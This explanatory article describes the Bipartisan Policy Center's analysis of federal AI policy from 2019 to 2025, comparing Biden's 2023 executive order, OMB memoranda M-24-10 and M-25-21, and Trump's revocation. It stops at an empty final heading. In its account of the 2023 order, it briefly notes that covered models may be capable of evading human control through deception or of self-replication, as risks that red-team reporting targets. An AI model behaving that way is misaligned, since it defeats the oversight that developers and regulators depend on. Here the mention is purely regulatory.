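# The Bipartisan Policy Center on federal AI executive actions from Biden to Trump

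## The Bipartisan Policy Center and how presidents make AI policy

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that helps Republicans and Democrats in Congress write policy together. It has worked on artificial intelligence since 2019. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and that July the White House published an AI Action Plan, a list of recommended actions for federal agencies. BPC's central claim about this period is that executive action cannot replace legislation. Judging that claim requires some background on BPC, including who funds it, and on what a president can do without Congress.

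### How BPC works

Four former Senate majority leaders founded BPC in 2007: Republicans Howard Baker and Bob Dole, and Democrats Tom Daschle and George Mitchell. The group grew out of a commission on energy policy that began work in 2002. In *Democracy depends on bipartisanship*, its statement of mission and history, BPC argues that when the parties are closely matched, members of Congress who want policy that can pass and last have to negotiate with the other side. It says it does not want to make politicians give up their partisan beliefs. BPC's preference for statutes over presidential directives follows fairly directly from its argument for negotiation.

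BPC does most of its work with Congress. It convenes task forces of former officials, experts and company representatives, briefs congressional aides, and answers requests for technical assistance, meaning help with analysis and the wording of bills. It also pairs members of Congress for visits to each other's districts. BPC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which covers both the think tank and its advocacy arm, reports more than 1,700 meetings with congressional offices, over 260 requests for technical assistance, 47 events, and 78 bills that passed a committee or a chamber. These figures cover all of BPC's work, including housing, health and tax, and do not show how much BPC contributed to any one bill.

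BPC's advocacy arm, BPC Action, is a separate nonprofit. BPC is a 501(c)(3) organization, a charity in American tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts and lobbying can make up only a limited part of its work. BPC Action is a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without that limit. BPC Action's *About Us* says that careful analysis alone "does not move the political process" and describes the group's business as "aggressive advocacy". BPC Action is much smaller than BPC. InfluenceWatch's *Bipartisan Policy Center Action*, a profile from a conservative watchdog site, puts its 2022 spending at $5.4 million, while BPC spent about $34.3 million in 2024. The two have separate boards with some overlap. Candi Wolff, head of global government affairs at Citigroup, chairs BPC Action's board and sits ex officio on BPC's.

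In December 2024, BPC Action (2024) urged House leaders to continue the chamber's bipartisan AI task force in the next Congress. BPC itself mostly publishes papers, files comments with agencies and trains staff.

### The Hurd-Kelly strategy

BPC's first large AI project began in October 2019, when Rep. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, announced that BPC would work with him and Rep. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, on a national AI strategy. Hurd and Kelly had been the senior Republican and Democrat on a House subcommittee that held hearings on AI in 2018. *BPC Announces New AI Initiative* listed four areas: leadership in research, a regulatory environment that would protect fairness and privacy without stifling innovation, a skilled workforce, and norms to protect national and economic security. BPC also promised an advisory group with members from business, academia, consumer advocacy, civil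 rights and national security.

Four white papers followed in 2020. According to BPC's *New BPC Report Explores AI & Ethics*, the ethics paper came last, after papers on the workforce, national security, and research and development. BPC wrote the security paper, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper describes BPC's effort as designed mainly to complement the work of the Obama and Trump administrations. At this stage, then, BPC saw Congress as joining work the White House had started, not as its rival.

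In *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, highlighted three of BPC's recommendations: a federal data privacy law, funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop optional technical standards, and the public release of benchmark datasets for some uses of AI. EPIC also wanted a privacy law, but it favored a mandatory baseline for standards.

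Hurd and Kelly first put the strategy into a concurrent resolution, a statement by both chambers that does not go to the president and has no legal force. BPC welcomed it in *National AI Strategy Resolution a Critical Step*, as did its affiliate BPC Action in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The resolution was referred to six House committees on September 16, 2020, and went no further, according to LegiScan's *US HCR116* (2020). On December 4, with Hurd about to retire, the sponsors tried again with a simple resolution, H.Res. 1250, which needed only the House's approval. ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* shows that the House agreed to it four days later without objection.

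The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1250* (2020) sets out five principles for a national AI strategy: global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research and development, and "ethics, reduced bias, fairness, and privacy". The House wanted more federal money for AI research and asked Congress to consider setting up a national computing and data resource. It favored talks with China and Russia on shared concerns about AI safety. It wanted regulation to start with a review of existing rules and to reflect the risk of each application, and it wanted agencies to work with industry and academics on voluntary standards. Congressional committees were to look for gaps in the law, advance privacy reforms and regularly oversee the executive branch's AI policies.

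BPC's part in this is well documented. In *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, his House floor speech, Kelly (2020) called the resolution the culmination of over a year's work with BPC. Hurd, in the Congressional Record (2020), also credited BPC with helping to develop the guidelines. In *A National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is Key to U.S. Leadership*, a statement released by Joann Donnellan, then-BPC president Jason Grumet counted 50 recommendations and 20 principles taken from the four papers. The resolution as a whole contained 78 actions, according to *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House* by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

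The resolution's effect is harder to identify. Nearly every proposal in it opens with "It is the sense of the House of Representatives", which expresses an opinion but isn't legally binding. In the same month, a defense bill that would have legal force was awaiting President Trump's signature. CSET's *Legislative Roundup End of Year Sprint Includes Major AI Proposals* noted that the bill authorized billions of dollars for AI research through the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and NIST. Trump vetoed the bill over matters unrelated to AI, but Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, and the National AI Initiative Act became law as part of it.

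BPC continued to treat the act and the resolution as a pair. In June 2023 it answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that was studying how to hold AI developers accountable. *BPC Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023) advised that the government's objectives should have bipartisan support and match the national strategy set out in both texts, so that they would stay consistent and durable. This was an early version of BPC's later argument about executive orders, though it relied partly on a resolution that no agency had to follow.

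The National AI Initiative Act also directed NIST to write a risk management framework for AI, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary set of practices for finding, measuring and reducing the harms an AI system might cause. In *BPC Statement on NIST AI RMF Launch*, BPC called it "a key step forward", praised NIST for consulting widely and promised to promote the framework among its own contacts. This position is consistent with BPC's 2020 request for voluntary standards.

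### AI 101 and the question of money

By the autumn of 2023, BPC had counted about 43 AI bills in the current Congress, most of them bipartisan. The figure appears in BPC's *Presentation to Research America on AI* (2023), slides for a group that promotes medical research, under the heading "Congress's Hurry Up and Wait Approach". BPC saw teaching the people who write the bills as part of the remedy. In March 2024 it announced AI 101, a program of workshops and online materials for congressional staff, with a curriculum developed under guidance from Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions. Tom Romanoff, who ran BPC's technology work, aimed it especially at aides who do not handle AI legislation directly. BPC has since said that it has briefed and engaged hundreds of staff through the program, on a page that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

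Google is the lead financial sponsor of AI 101, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) disclosed in its launch announcement. The announcement also quoted Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and a member of BPC's President's Council. In The Hill's *Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed ‘AI 101’ for Congress*, Romanoff said that Google had played no role in crafting the curriculum and that BPC keeps "fierce independence" from its funders on editorial matters.

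Companies paid for the earlier work too. BPC's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* thanks Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday for "generous financial support". It also lists people who informed the papers or commented on drafts. They include staff of Amazon, Palantir and Workday, which all sell AI products, and Madhu Beriwal, the founder of IEM, who sat on BPC's board in 2024. The list also includes people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. BPC notes that inclusion does not mean endorsement.

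BPC's annual report for 2024 groups donors by size of gift. Google and large foundations such as Hewlett and Pew each gave at least $1 million, in a year when BPC's total revenue was $35.7 million. Amazon gave between $500,000 and $999,999, the chipmaker NVIDIA between $50,000 and $99,999, and OpenAI between $10,000 and $24,999. These gifts went to BPC as a whole, and the report does not show how much was spent on AI work.

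In 2013 Ken Silverstein and Diego Arene-Morley, writing for Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, accused BPC of advocating policies that benefit its donors "under the guise of independent scholarship". DeSmog's profile *Bipartisan Policy Center* quotes the accusation and names energy and oil companies among those donors. The accusation came six years before BPC's AI work, but a preference for optional standards suits companies that sell AI. It also suited the House, which adopted H.Res. 1250 without objection, so donors aren't necessarily the reason for it. BPC's funding is a good reason to check its account of each presidential document against the document itself.

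### Four instruments

H.Res. 1250 lists what the federal government had done about AI up to 2020, and nearly everything on the list came from the executive branch. Presidents move first because they can act alone, though how far they can go depends on the type of executive action they use.

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has given the president that power. The 2023 order (Executive Order 14110), for example, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers of the largest AI models.

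Orders often leave the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management and instructs them through memoranda. The first Trump administration used orders and memoranda together. Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, made AI research a priority for agencies and directed OMB to write guidance on how they should regulate AI in the private sector, which OMB issued in November 2020. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, dealt with the government's own use of AI and requires agencies to keep an inventory of the AI they use or plan to use, apart from classified and sensitive cases.

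An action plan has the least legal force. It lays out for agencies and the public what the administration wants, but each item needs a further step, such as a new order, an agency rule or a bill, before anyone has to comply.

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It can create duties for companies and states as well as agencies. It can also fund programs, usually in two stages. One law authorizes a program, and a later one, called an appropriation, pays for it. The billions in the 2020 defense bill were authorizations, so the research agencies still needed Congress to appropriate the money. Codification means writing an existing policy into a statute, which the next president cannot repeal.

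| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | New money? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; others only under powers Congress has granted | No | Any later president; Congress, by statute |
| OMB memorandum | OMB | Federal agencies | No | OMB, under the same or a later president; Congress, by statute |
| Action plan | The White House | Nobody directly | No | The same or a later administration |
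| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Whomever it names, including companies and states | Yes, through appropriations | Congress, by another statute |

Courts can strike down any of these that violates the law or the Constitution, though an action plan usually contains nothing to strike down.

### Dates

- February 11, 2019: President Trump signs Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI.
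- November 17, 2020: OMB issues its guidance to agencies on regulating AI.
- December 3, 2020: Trump signs Executive Order 13960 on the government's own use of AI.
- December 8, 2020: The House adopts H.Res. 1250.
- January 1, 2021: The National AI Initiative Act becomes law over Trump's veto of the defense bill.
- January 26, 2023: NIST publishes its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order.
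- March 28, 2024: OMB issues memorandum M-24-10 on how agencies use AI.
- January 20, 2025: Trump, back in office, revokes the 2023 order.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, the January 2025 order, which calls for a new action plan.
- April 3, 2025: OMB replaces M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.

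## What BPC said about Biden's 2023 order and the guidance to agencies

BPC's *Key Takeaways*, a blog post on the 2023 order, opens by calling the order "a significant step" toward common federal standards for AI and a "pivotal moment", and by noting that it matched the strategy behind H.Res. 1250. The ten takeaways that follow mostly describe the order rather than evaluate it. The post ends by warning that a later president could revoke the order.

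The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) mainly assigns tasks to named officials, with deadlines counted in days from the signing. The verb in each assignment shows how binding it is. Some officials "shall" do something by a certain date, while others need only "consider" it. Biden only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to act. BPC's summaries sometimes blur these differences.

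### The reporting rule for the largest models

BPC's first takeaway is about safety reporting, the part of the order that affected private companies most directly. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let presidents direct industry toward national defense, and the act also allows the government to collect information from companies. Citing the act, Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model".

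The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers), and works in many settings. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards against misuse.

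Companies had to report their current and planned training work and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the parameter values needed to copy it) and how those weights were protected. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, and describe what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on such testing, the results had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

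The secretary of commerce was to decide which models the rule covered. Until then, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

The order gives no method for estimating a training run in advance. The usual estimate is 6 x parameters x training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

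6 x 10^12 x (2 x 10^13) = 1.2 x 10^26 operations

The rule covers this model, but with 15 trillion tokens it would need 9 x 10^25 operations and fall just short of the higher threshold. A biological model with 20 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would need 1.2 x 10^23 operations, enough to pass the lower threshold.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they trained a model. They had to disclose the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster that sat in one data center, had very fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum throughout.

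BPC correctly said that the rule rested on the Defense Production Act and covered test results and security measures. It gave no threshold and did not mention computing clusters or model weights, so a congressional aide could not have learned from the post which companies had to report. It also left out Biden's related instruction to the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models. Biden relied on a different statute for that instruction, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

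The rule required disclosure and nothing more. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

### Infrastructure, generative AI and foreign policy

BPC made a small mistake about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. It wrote that the order required the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to develop tools and testbeds for evaluating AI, but the order gave that task to Energy, whose tools had to check whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. Homeland Security had to collect yearly risk assessments from other agencies and incorporate NIST's risk management framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners.

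BPC's summary omits that, once Homeland Security had finished the guidelines, White House officials had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making all or part of them mandatory. BPC had supported NIST's framework as a voluntary tool, and in this post it presented the order as building on voluntary initiatives. It took no position on the order's move toward regulation here.

BPC wrote that the Commerce Department would develop guidance on watermarking, which embeds a hidden mark in AI-made text, images or sound, to help Americans recognize such content. The order gave Commerce 240 days to report on existing techniques and another 180 to write guidance. OMB then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label the content they publish, but no step required private companies to label theirs. If each step had taken its full time, OMB's guidance would have been due in June 2025, five months after Trump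 revoked the order.

BPC's foreign policy takeaway is a fair summary of the order. Under the order, the State Department was to lead work with allies on managing AI risks, and the Commerce Department had 270 days to plan American engagement on technical standards.

### Civil rights, workers and privacy

According to BPC, the order "encourages greater research and standards" against discrimination in benefits, criminal justice, housing and hiring. Much of the order was firmer and set deadlines for agencies. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant-screening systems that might violate fair housing law. The Department of Health and Human Services also had 180 days to plan how states should use automated systems in benefit programs,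 including how people could appeal to a human reviewer.

BPC overstated the requirement on training for state and local investigators. It presented the training as a task for the Justice Department, but the attorney general only had to consider providing it.

The order gave the Labor Department 180 days to publish best practices for employers on job losses, working conditions and the collection of data about staff. BPC listed most of these topics but did not say that the practices were optional. Other agencies only had to consider encouraging their use.

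BPC was clearest about the order's limits in its summary of the privacy provisions, which began "In the absence of comprehensive federal consumer data privacy laws". The order directed OMB to review the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers and to ask the public how to improve privacy impact assessments, the government's reviews of how its systems handle personal data. It also directed NIST and the National Science Foundation to support techniques for analyzing data without exposing individuals, but none of these measures gave consumers new rights against companies.

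### Talent and research

BPC's takeaway about hiring is accurate. The order gave the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to review whether agencies needed a faster way to hire AI specialists and 120 days to issue guidance on using existing pay incentives.

BPC assessed the order's immigration provisions in a separate post, *Beyond the AI Executive Order*. It commended the administration for trying to attract skilled workers and particularly welcomed a review of the Labor Department's list of occupations with worker shortages, which the department had not updated since 1991. But BPC argued that an order could achieve only "marginal change" within existing immigration law. Congress caps H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. BPC calculated that over 75% of people registered for fiscal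 year 2024 would not get a visa. Employment-based green cards were limited to 140,000 a year, a cap set in 1990, and had a backlog of about 1.3 million people.

BPC also doubted that the government could deliver the promised visa appointments without more money. It overstated one item, saying that visa holders already in the country would be able to renew without leaving, when the order required the secretary of state only to consider such a program.

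On research, BPC highlighted the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. The order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot version and 540 days to set up at least four AI research institutes, in addition to the 25 it already funded. BPC did not mention that the resource was a pilot, or that all work under the order depended on money Congress had made available.

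BPC's ten takeaways omit several parts of the order, including a program to track medical errors caused by AI, a study of models whose weights anyone can download, and screening of synthetic DNA purchases. They also omit the instruction to OMB to write rules for the government's own use of AI. That instruction soon led to the most detailed requirements of the period.

### M-24-10, step by step

OMB published draft guidance on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. OMB received 208 written comments on the draft, according to its response to them, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024) reported the release of the final version on March 28, 2024, the last of the 150 days the order allowed.

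The final version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), is better known by its number, M-24-10. The memorandum drew on Biden's 2023 order and two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. It applied to nearly all federal agencies but excluded AI in national security systems.

Each agency had to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days. Agencies could give the job to an existing official, such as the head of information technology, if that person had significant expertise in AI. The officer had to promote useful AI, manage its risks and make sure the agency followed the memorandum. The largest agencies also needed a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, that met at least twice a year.

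Agencies had to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list. Trump's Executive Order 13960 had already called for inventories, but Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) describes weak and inconsistent implementation of that order and two other early directives. From 2024, M-24-10 also required agencies to identify the uses that could affect people's rights or safety and explain how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies did not have to publish individual uses.

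An AI system was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person's or organization's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The term "principal basis" was open to dispute, since officials often weigh a computer's score alongside other evidence. OMB therefore listed uses it presumed were safety-impacting, such as controlling dams and power grids, and uses it presumed were rights-impacting, such as crime prediction and tenant screening. A Chief AI Officer could remove a listed use from its category only after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the removal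 to OMB.

Agencies had to follow minimum practices for both categories. Before using a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering its purpose, risks and data, test the system in realistic conditions, and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it, repeat a human review at least once a year, train the staff who ran it, keep humans involved in significant decisions, and describe it to the public in plain language. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to look for discrimination, consult affected communities, notify people of adverse decisions, and, where practicable, offer human review and a way to opt out.

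If an agency used AI to flag benefit claims as fraudulent, OMB presumed that the system affected rights. The agency would have to check whether the system flagged some groups unfairly, tell people when it led to a decision against them, and give them a way to contest that decision where practicable. The agency would not have to let claimants opt out, because M-24-10 exempted systems used only to detect fraud from that requirement.

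Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. OMB could extend the deadline for a particular use by up to a year. Chief AI Officers, who were also in charge of promoting AI at their agencies, could waive a practice if following it would make people less safe, weaken their rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". They had to justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB and, where the law allowed, publish a summary.

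Two weeks after the deadline, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses in the two categories and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to *AI in Action*, a federal progress report. Some of the remaining uses had extensions. Agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, up from 710 in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Explore the role of AI in the U.S. federal government*. Some of that increase may come from better reporting.

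OMB issued a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, in September 2024. It required agencies to bring contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into line with M-24-10. It also told them to avoid depending on one supplier. It did not cover common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text.

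| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| May 27, 2024 | Name a Chief AI Officer |
| September 24, 2024 | Publish a plan for complying with M-24-10 |
| November 1, 2024 | Identify contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI |
| December 1, 2024 | Apply the minimum practices, and bring those contracts into line, or stop using the AI |
| March 23, 2025 | Start applying M-24-18 to other new AI contracts |
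| March 28, 2025 | Publish an AI strategy (largest agencies only) |

The Trump administration replaced both memoranda only weeks after the last two deadlines but kept the Chief AI Officers, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes.

### BPC on AI in government

A search found no BPC statement devoted to M-24-10, its draft or M-24-18. Other Washington groups responded to the draft. In CDT's *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the minimum practices. NIST's list of groups that commented on its assignments under the 2023 order includes CSET and EPIC but not BPC.

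BPC came closest to the subject in May 2024, when Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators from both parties published a roadmap for AI legislation. In *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, BPC backed a federal privacy law, protections for patients, and more openness about how much energy data centers use. In one passage on AI in government, it mainly asked for "AI-ready data", meaning federal data that AI systems can readily find and use. BPC's *AI-Ready Open Data* explains that researchers spend up to 80% of their time getting data into usable form.

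OMB had addressed some of the same issues in M-24-10, which recommended that agencies improve how they share and manage data for AI and check it for quality and bias. The Commerce Department later went into more detail in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025), a set of guidelines for publishing data.

M-24-10 told agencies to shift existing resources or ask for more through the budget process. BPC wanted Congress to fund NIST's work and to keep AI funding separate from general technology budgets, so that AI projects would not compete with cybersecurity upgrades. BPC also suggested lending employees who know AI to agencies just starting to use it.

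On taxes, BPC asked policymakers to write guidelines for using AI to answer taxpayers' questions and to screen for improper payments. It did not mention that M-24-10, then two months old, already set rules for some of this work. In that memo, OMB presumed that AI affected people's rights when agencies used it to detect benefit fraud or to choose whom to audit.

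## The 2025 revocation, the new agency guidance and the AI Action Plan

BPC had warned that a later president could revoke the 2023 order. Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, with the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's executive orders and memoranda. The AI order is number 59 on the list, between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening paragraphs, Trump criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but gives no reason for revoking the AI order. A search found no BPC statement on the revocation.

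### What the revocation changed

Revoking an executive order withdraws the president's instructions from that day on. Agencies can drop unfinished tasks unless another law or order requires them. Completed work stays in place until someone with the authority withdraws it. An agency can withdraw guidance fairly quickly, but to repeal a final regulation it usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments first. Two days after the revocation, lawyers at the firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that attention would now turn to the projects Biden's order had started.

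The revocation's biggest immediate effect was on the reporting rule for the largest models. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation in September 2024 but had not finished it, and no presidential instruction now required it to do so. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a future president could order the reports again.

Agencies had already finished much of the other work. NIST, for example, had published voluntary guidance on the risks of generative AI in July 2024, and the revocation did not withdraw it. In MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, said agencies had put significant time into such guidance and that it largely matched Trump's first-term priorities. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the change of direction in *Trump's New AI Executive Order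 Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess* but expected many of Biden's policies to remain.

Some of Biden's AI policy never depended on the 2023 order. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* that the institute had a separate legal foundation but an unclear future. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. R Street had wanted Trump to insist that Congress authorize any such body and define its powers. Congress had not done so, leaving the administration to decide whether the institute survived.

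Trump also left two of Biden's last orders in force, according to Longterm Wiki's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, a summary of the Wiley alert. One dealt with cybersecurity and the other with building AI data centers on federal land. Trump revoked the data center order six months later, when he signed his own.

The 2023 order had also amended a 2015 order in which President Barack Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In a March 2025 letter to the House speaker, published in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that the emergency remained in effect.

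### The January 2025 order

On January 23 Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to review all agency actions under the 2023 order and identify any that might conflict with that policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind these where appropriate and lawful. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

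The review had to begin immediately, but Trump set no deadline for it and did not require his advisers to publish the results. The order alone therefore does not show how much of Biden's program the administration undid.

OMB had 60 days to revise Biden's memorandum M-24-10 and its companion on purchasing, M-24-18, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to send him an action plan. OMB issued its replacements on April 3, ten days late. M-24-10 stayed in force for the 73 days between the revocation of Biden's order and that date, because revoking an order does not automatically cancel a memorandum and OMB had also relied on two statutes.

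### M-24-10 and M-25-21 compared

The new memorandum on agencies' use of AI is M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It keeps most of M-24-10's management structure but has fewer protections for people affected by an agency's decisions.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | Every agency, by May 27, 2024 | Every agency, by June 2, 2025; existing officers could stay |
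| Governance board | Largest agencies | Largest agencies |
| Inventory of AI uses | At least yearly, with a public version | At least yearly, with a public version |
| Risk categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact", which covers both |
| Before use | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent review | Impact assessment that includes an independent review; testing |
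| During use | Monitoring, yearly human review, staff training, human oversight, plain-language description for the public | Monitoring with periodic human review, staff training, human oversight |
| Extra duties to people affected | For rights-impacting AI: check for discrimination, consult communities, give notice of adverse decisions, offer human review and an opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal where appropriate; feedback from users and the public where appropriate |
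| Deadline for these practices | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer, in writing, with a report to OMB | Much the same, plus an exemption for small pilot programs |
| AI strategy (largest agencies) | March 28, 2025 | September 30, 2025 |

An AI system is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB kept the disputed phrase "principal basis" and a list of uses it presumes are high-impact.

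Merging the categories removed several specific protections that had applied to systems affecting people's rights. It also added a duty to offer appeals, where appropriate, for systems that affect safety, such as software that controls a dam, though few people will need to appeal that kind of decision.

M-25-21 also moved the deadline, giving agencies a year from April 2025 to document that they were following the new practices. Agencies that had already done the work could build on it, and those that had fallen behind got more time.

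Gourley pointed out in *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* that agencies also had 270 days, until late December 2025, to write policies on generative AI, such as the chatbots their staff use.

OMB published its new purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, on the same day. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from October 2025. As in M-24-18, OMB told agencies to avoid depending on one supplier. It also told them to favor AI made in the United States and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission. In *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, Brown, Pozza and other Wiley lawyers (2025) took the two memoranda as a sign that the administration wanted to set AI policy quickly.

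### A benefits decision under both memoranda

Suppose a federal agency uses AI to score applications for a disability benefit, and staff reject most applicants with low scores. The score is a principal basis for deciding who gets the benefit, so OMB would presume that the system was rights-impacting under M-24-10 and high-impact under M-25-21. Having an employee sign each rejection letter would not exempt the agency from the minimum practices.

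Under OMB's 2024 rules, the agency would have to follow the minimum practices for both categories and the extra ones for rights-impacting AI. If the system treated some groups of applicants unfairly, the agency would have to correct it or stop using it. Applicants could also ask for a person to handle their case from the start, where practicable, though people whose claims an agency screens only for fraud could not.

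The agency would still have to test the system and assess its impact under M-25-21. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs, and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not develop the system has to review the assessment, and an official has to accept the remaining risk in writing. Staff need training, and applicants should have access to a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate.

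M-25-21 doesn't separately require agencies to compare how an AI system treats different groups, although civil rights law still applies and a careful assessment might include the comparison. It also doesn't provide a general right to opt out or specifically require agencies to notify people of adverse decisions. Other laws usually require an agency to tell applicants that it has rejected them, but the notice might not mention AI. An applicant who doesn't know that a score influenced the decision will have a hard time challenging the score.

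The agency could also begin with a pilot. M-25-21 exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks them and participants can choose whether to take part "where possible". If people needed the benefit to pay their rent, whether they could decline to take part would depend largely on how the agency interpreted that phrase.

Neither memorandum would cover a state agency that made the same decision. This is a large gap, because states decide who qualifies for food assistance and most Medicaid coverage, even though the federal government pays much of the cost.

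### Continuity or a fundamental shift

The White House presented the new memoranda as a fundamental shift from Biden's approach. Its announcement (White House, 2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The administration wanted Chief AI Officers to advocate for AI instead of managing a compliance system.

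The Brookings article on the memoranda, which has "continuity" in its title, reached the opposite conclusion. The table mostly supports Brookings on how agencies manage AI, since the officers, boards, inventories, impact assessments and waivers all survived, and some of them build on Trump's 2020 order. The Digital Government Hub's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) likewise describes a memorandum that promotes AI while keeping safeguards for civil rights and privacy.

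The White House has a better case on the purpose of the rules and on the protections for the public. To a rejected applicant, losing the opt-out would matter more than keeping the governance board. Even so, "fundamental" is too strong for a memorandum that still requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices.

### The AI Action Plan

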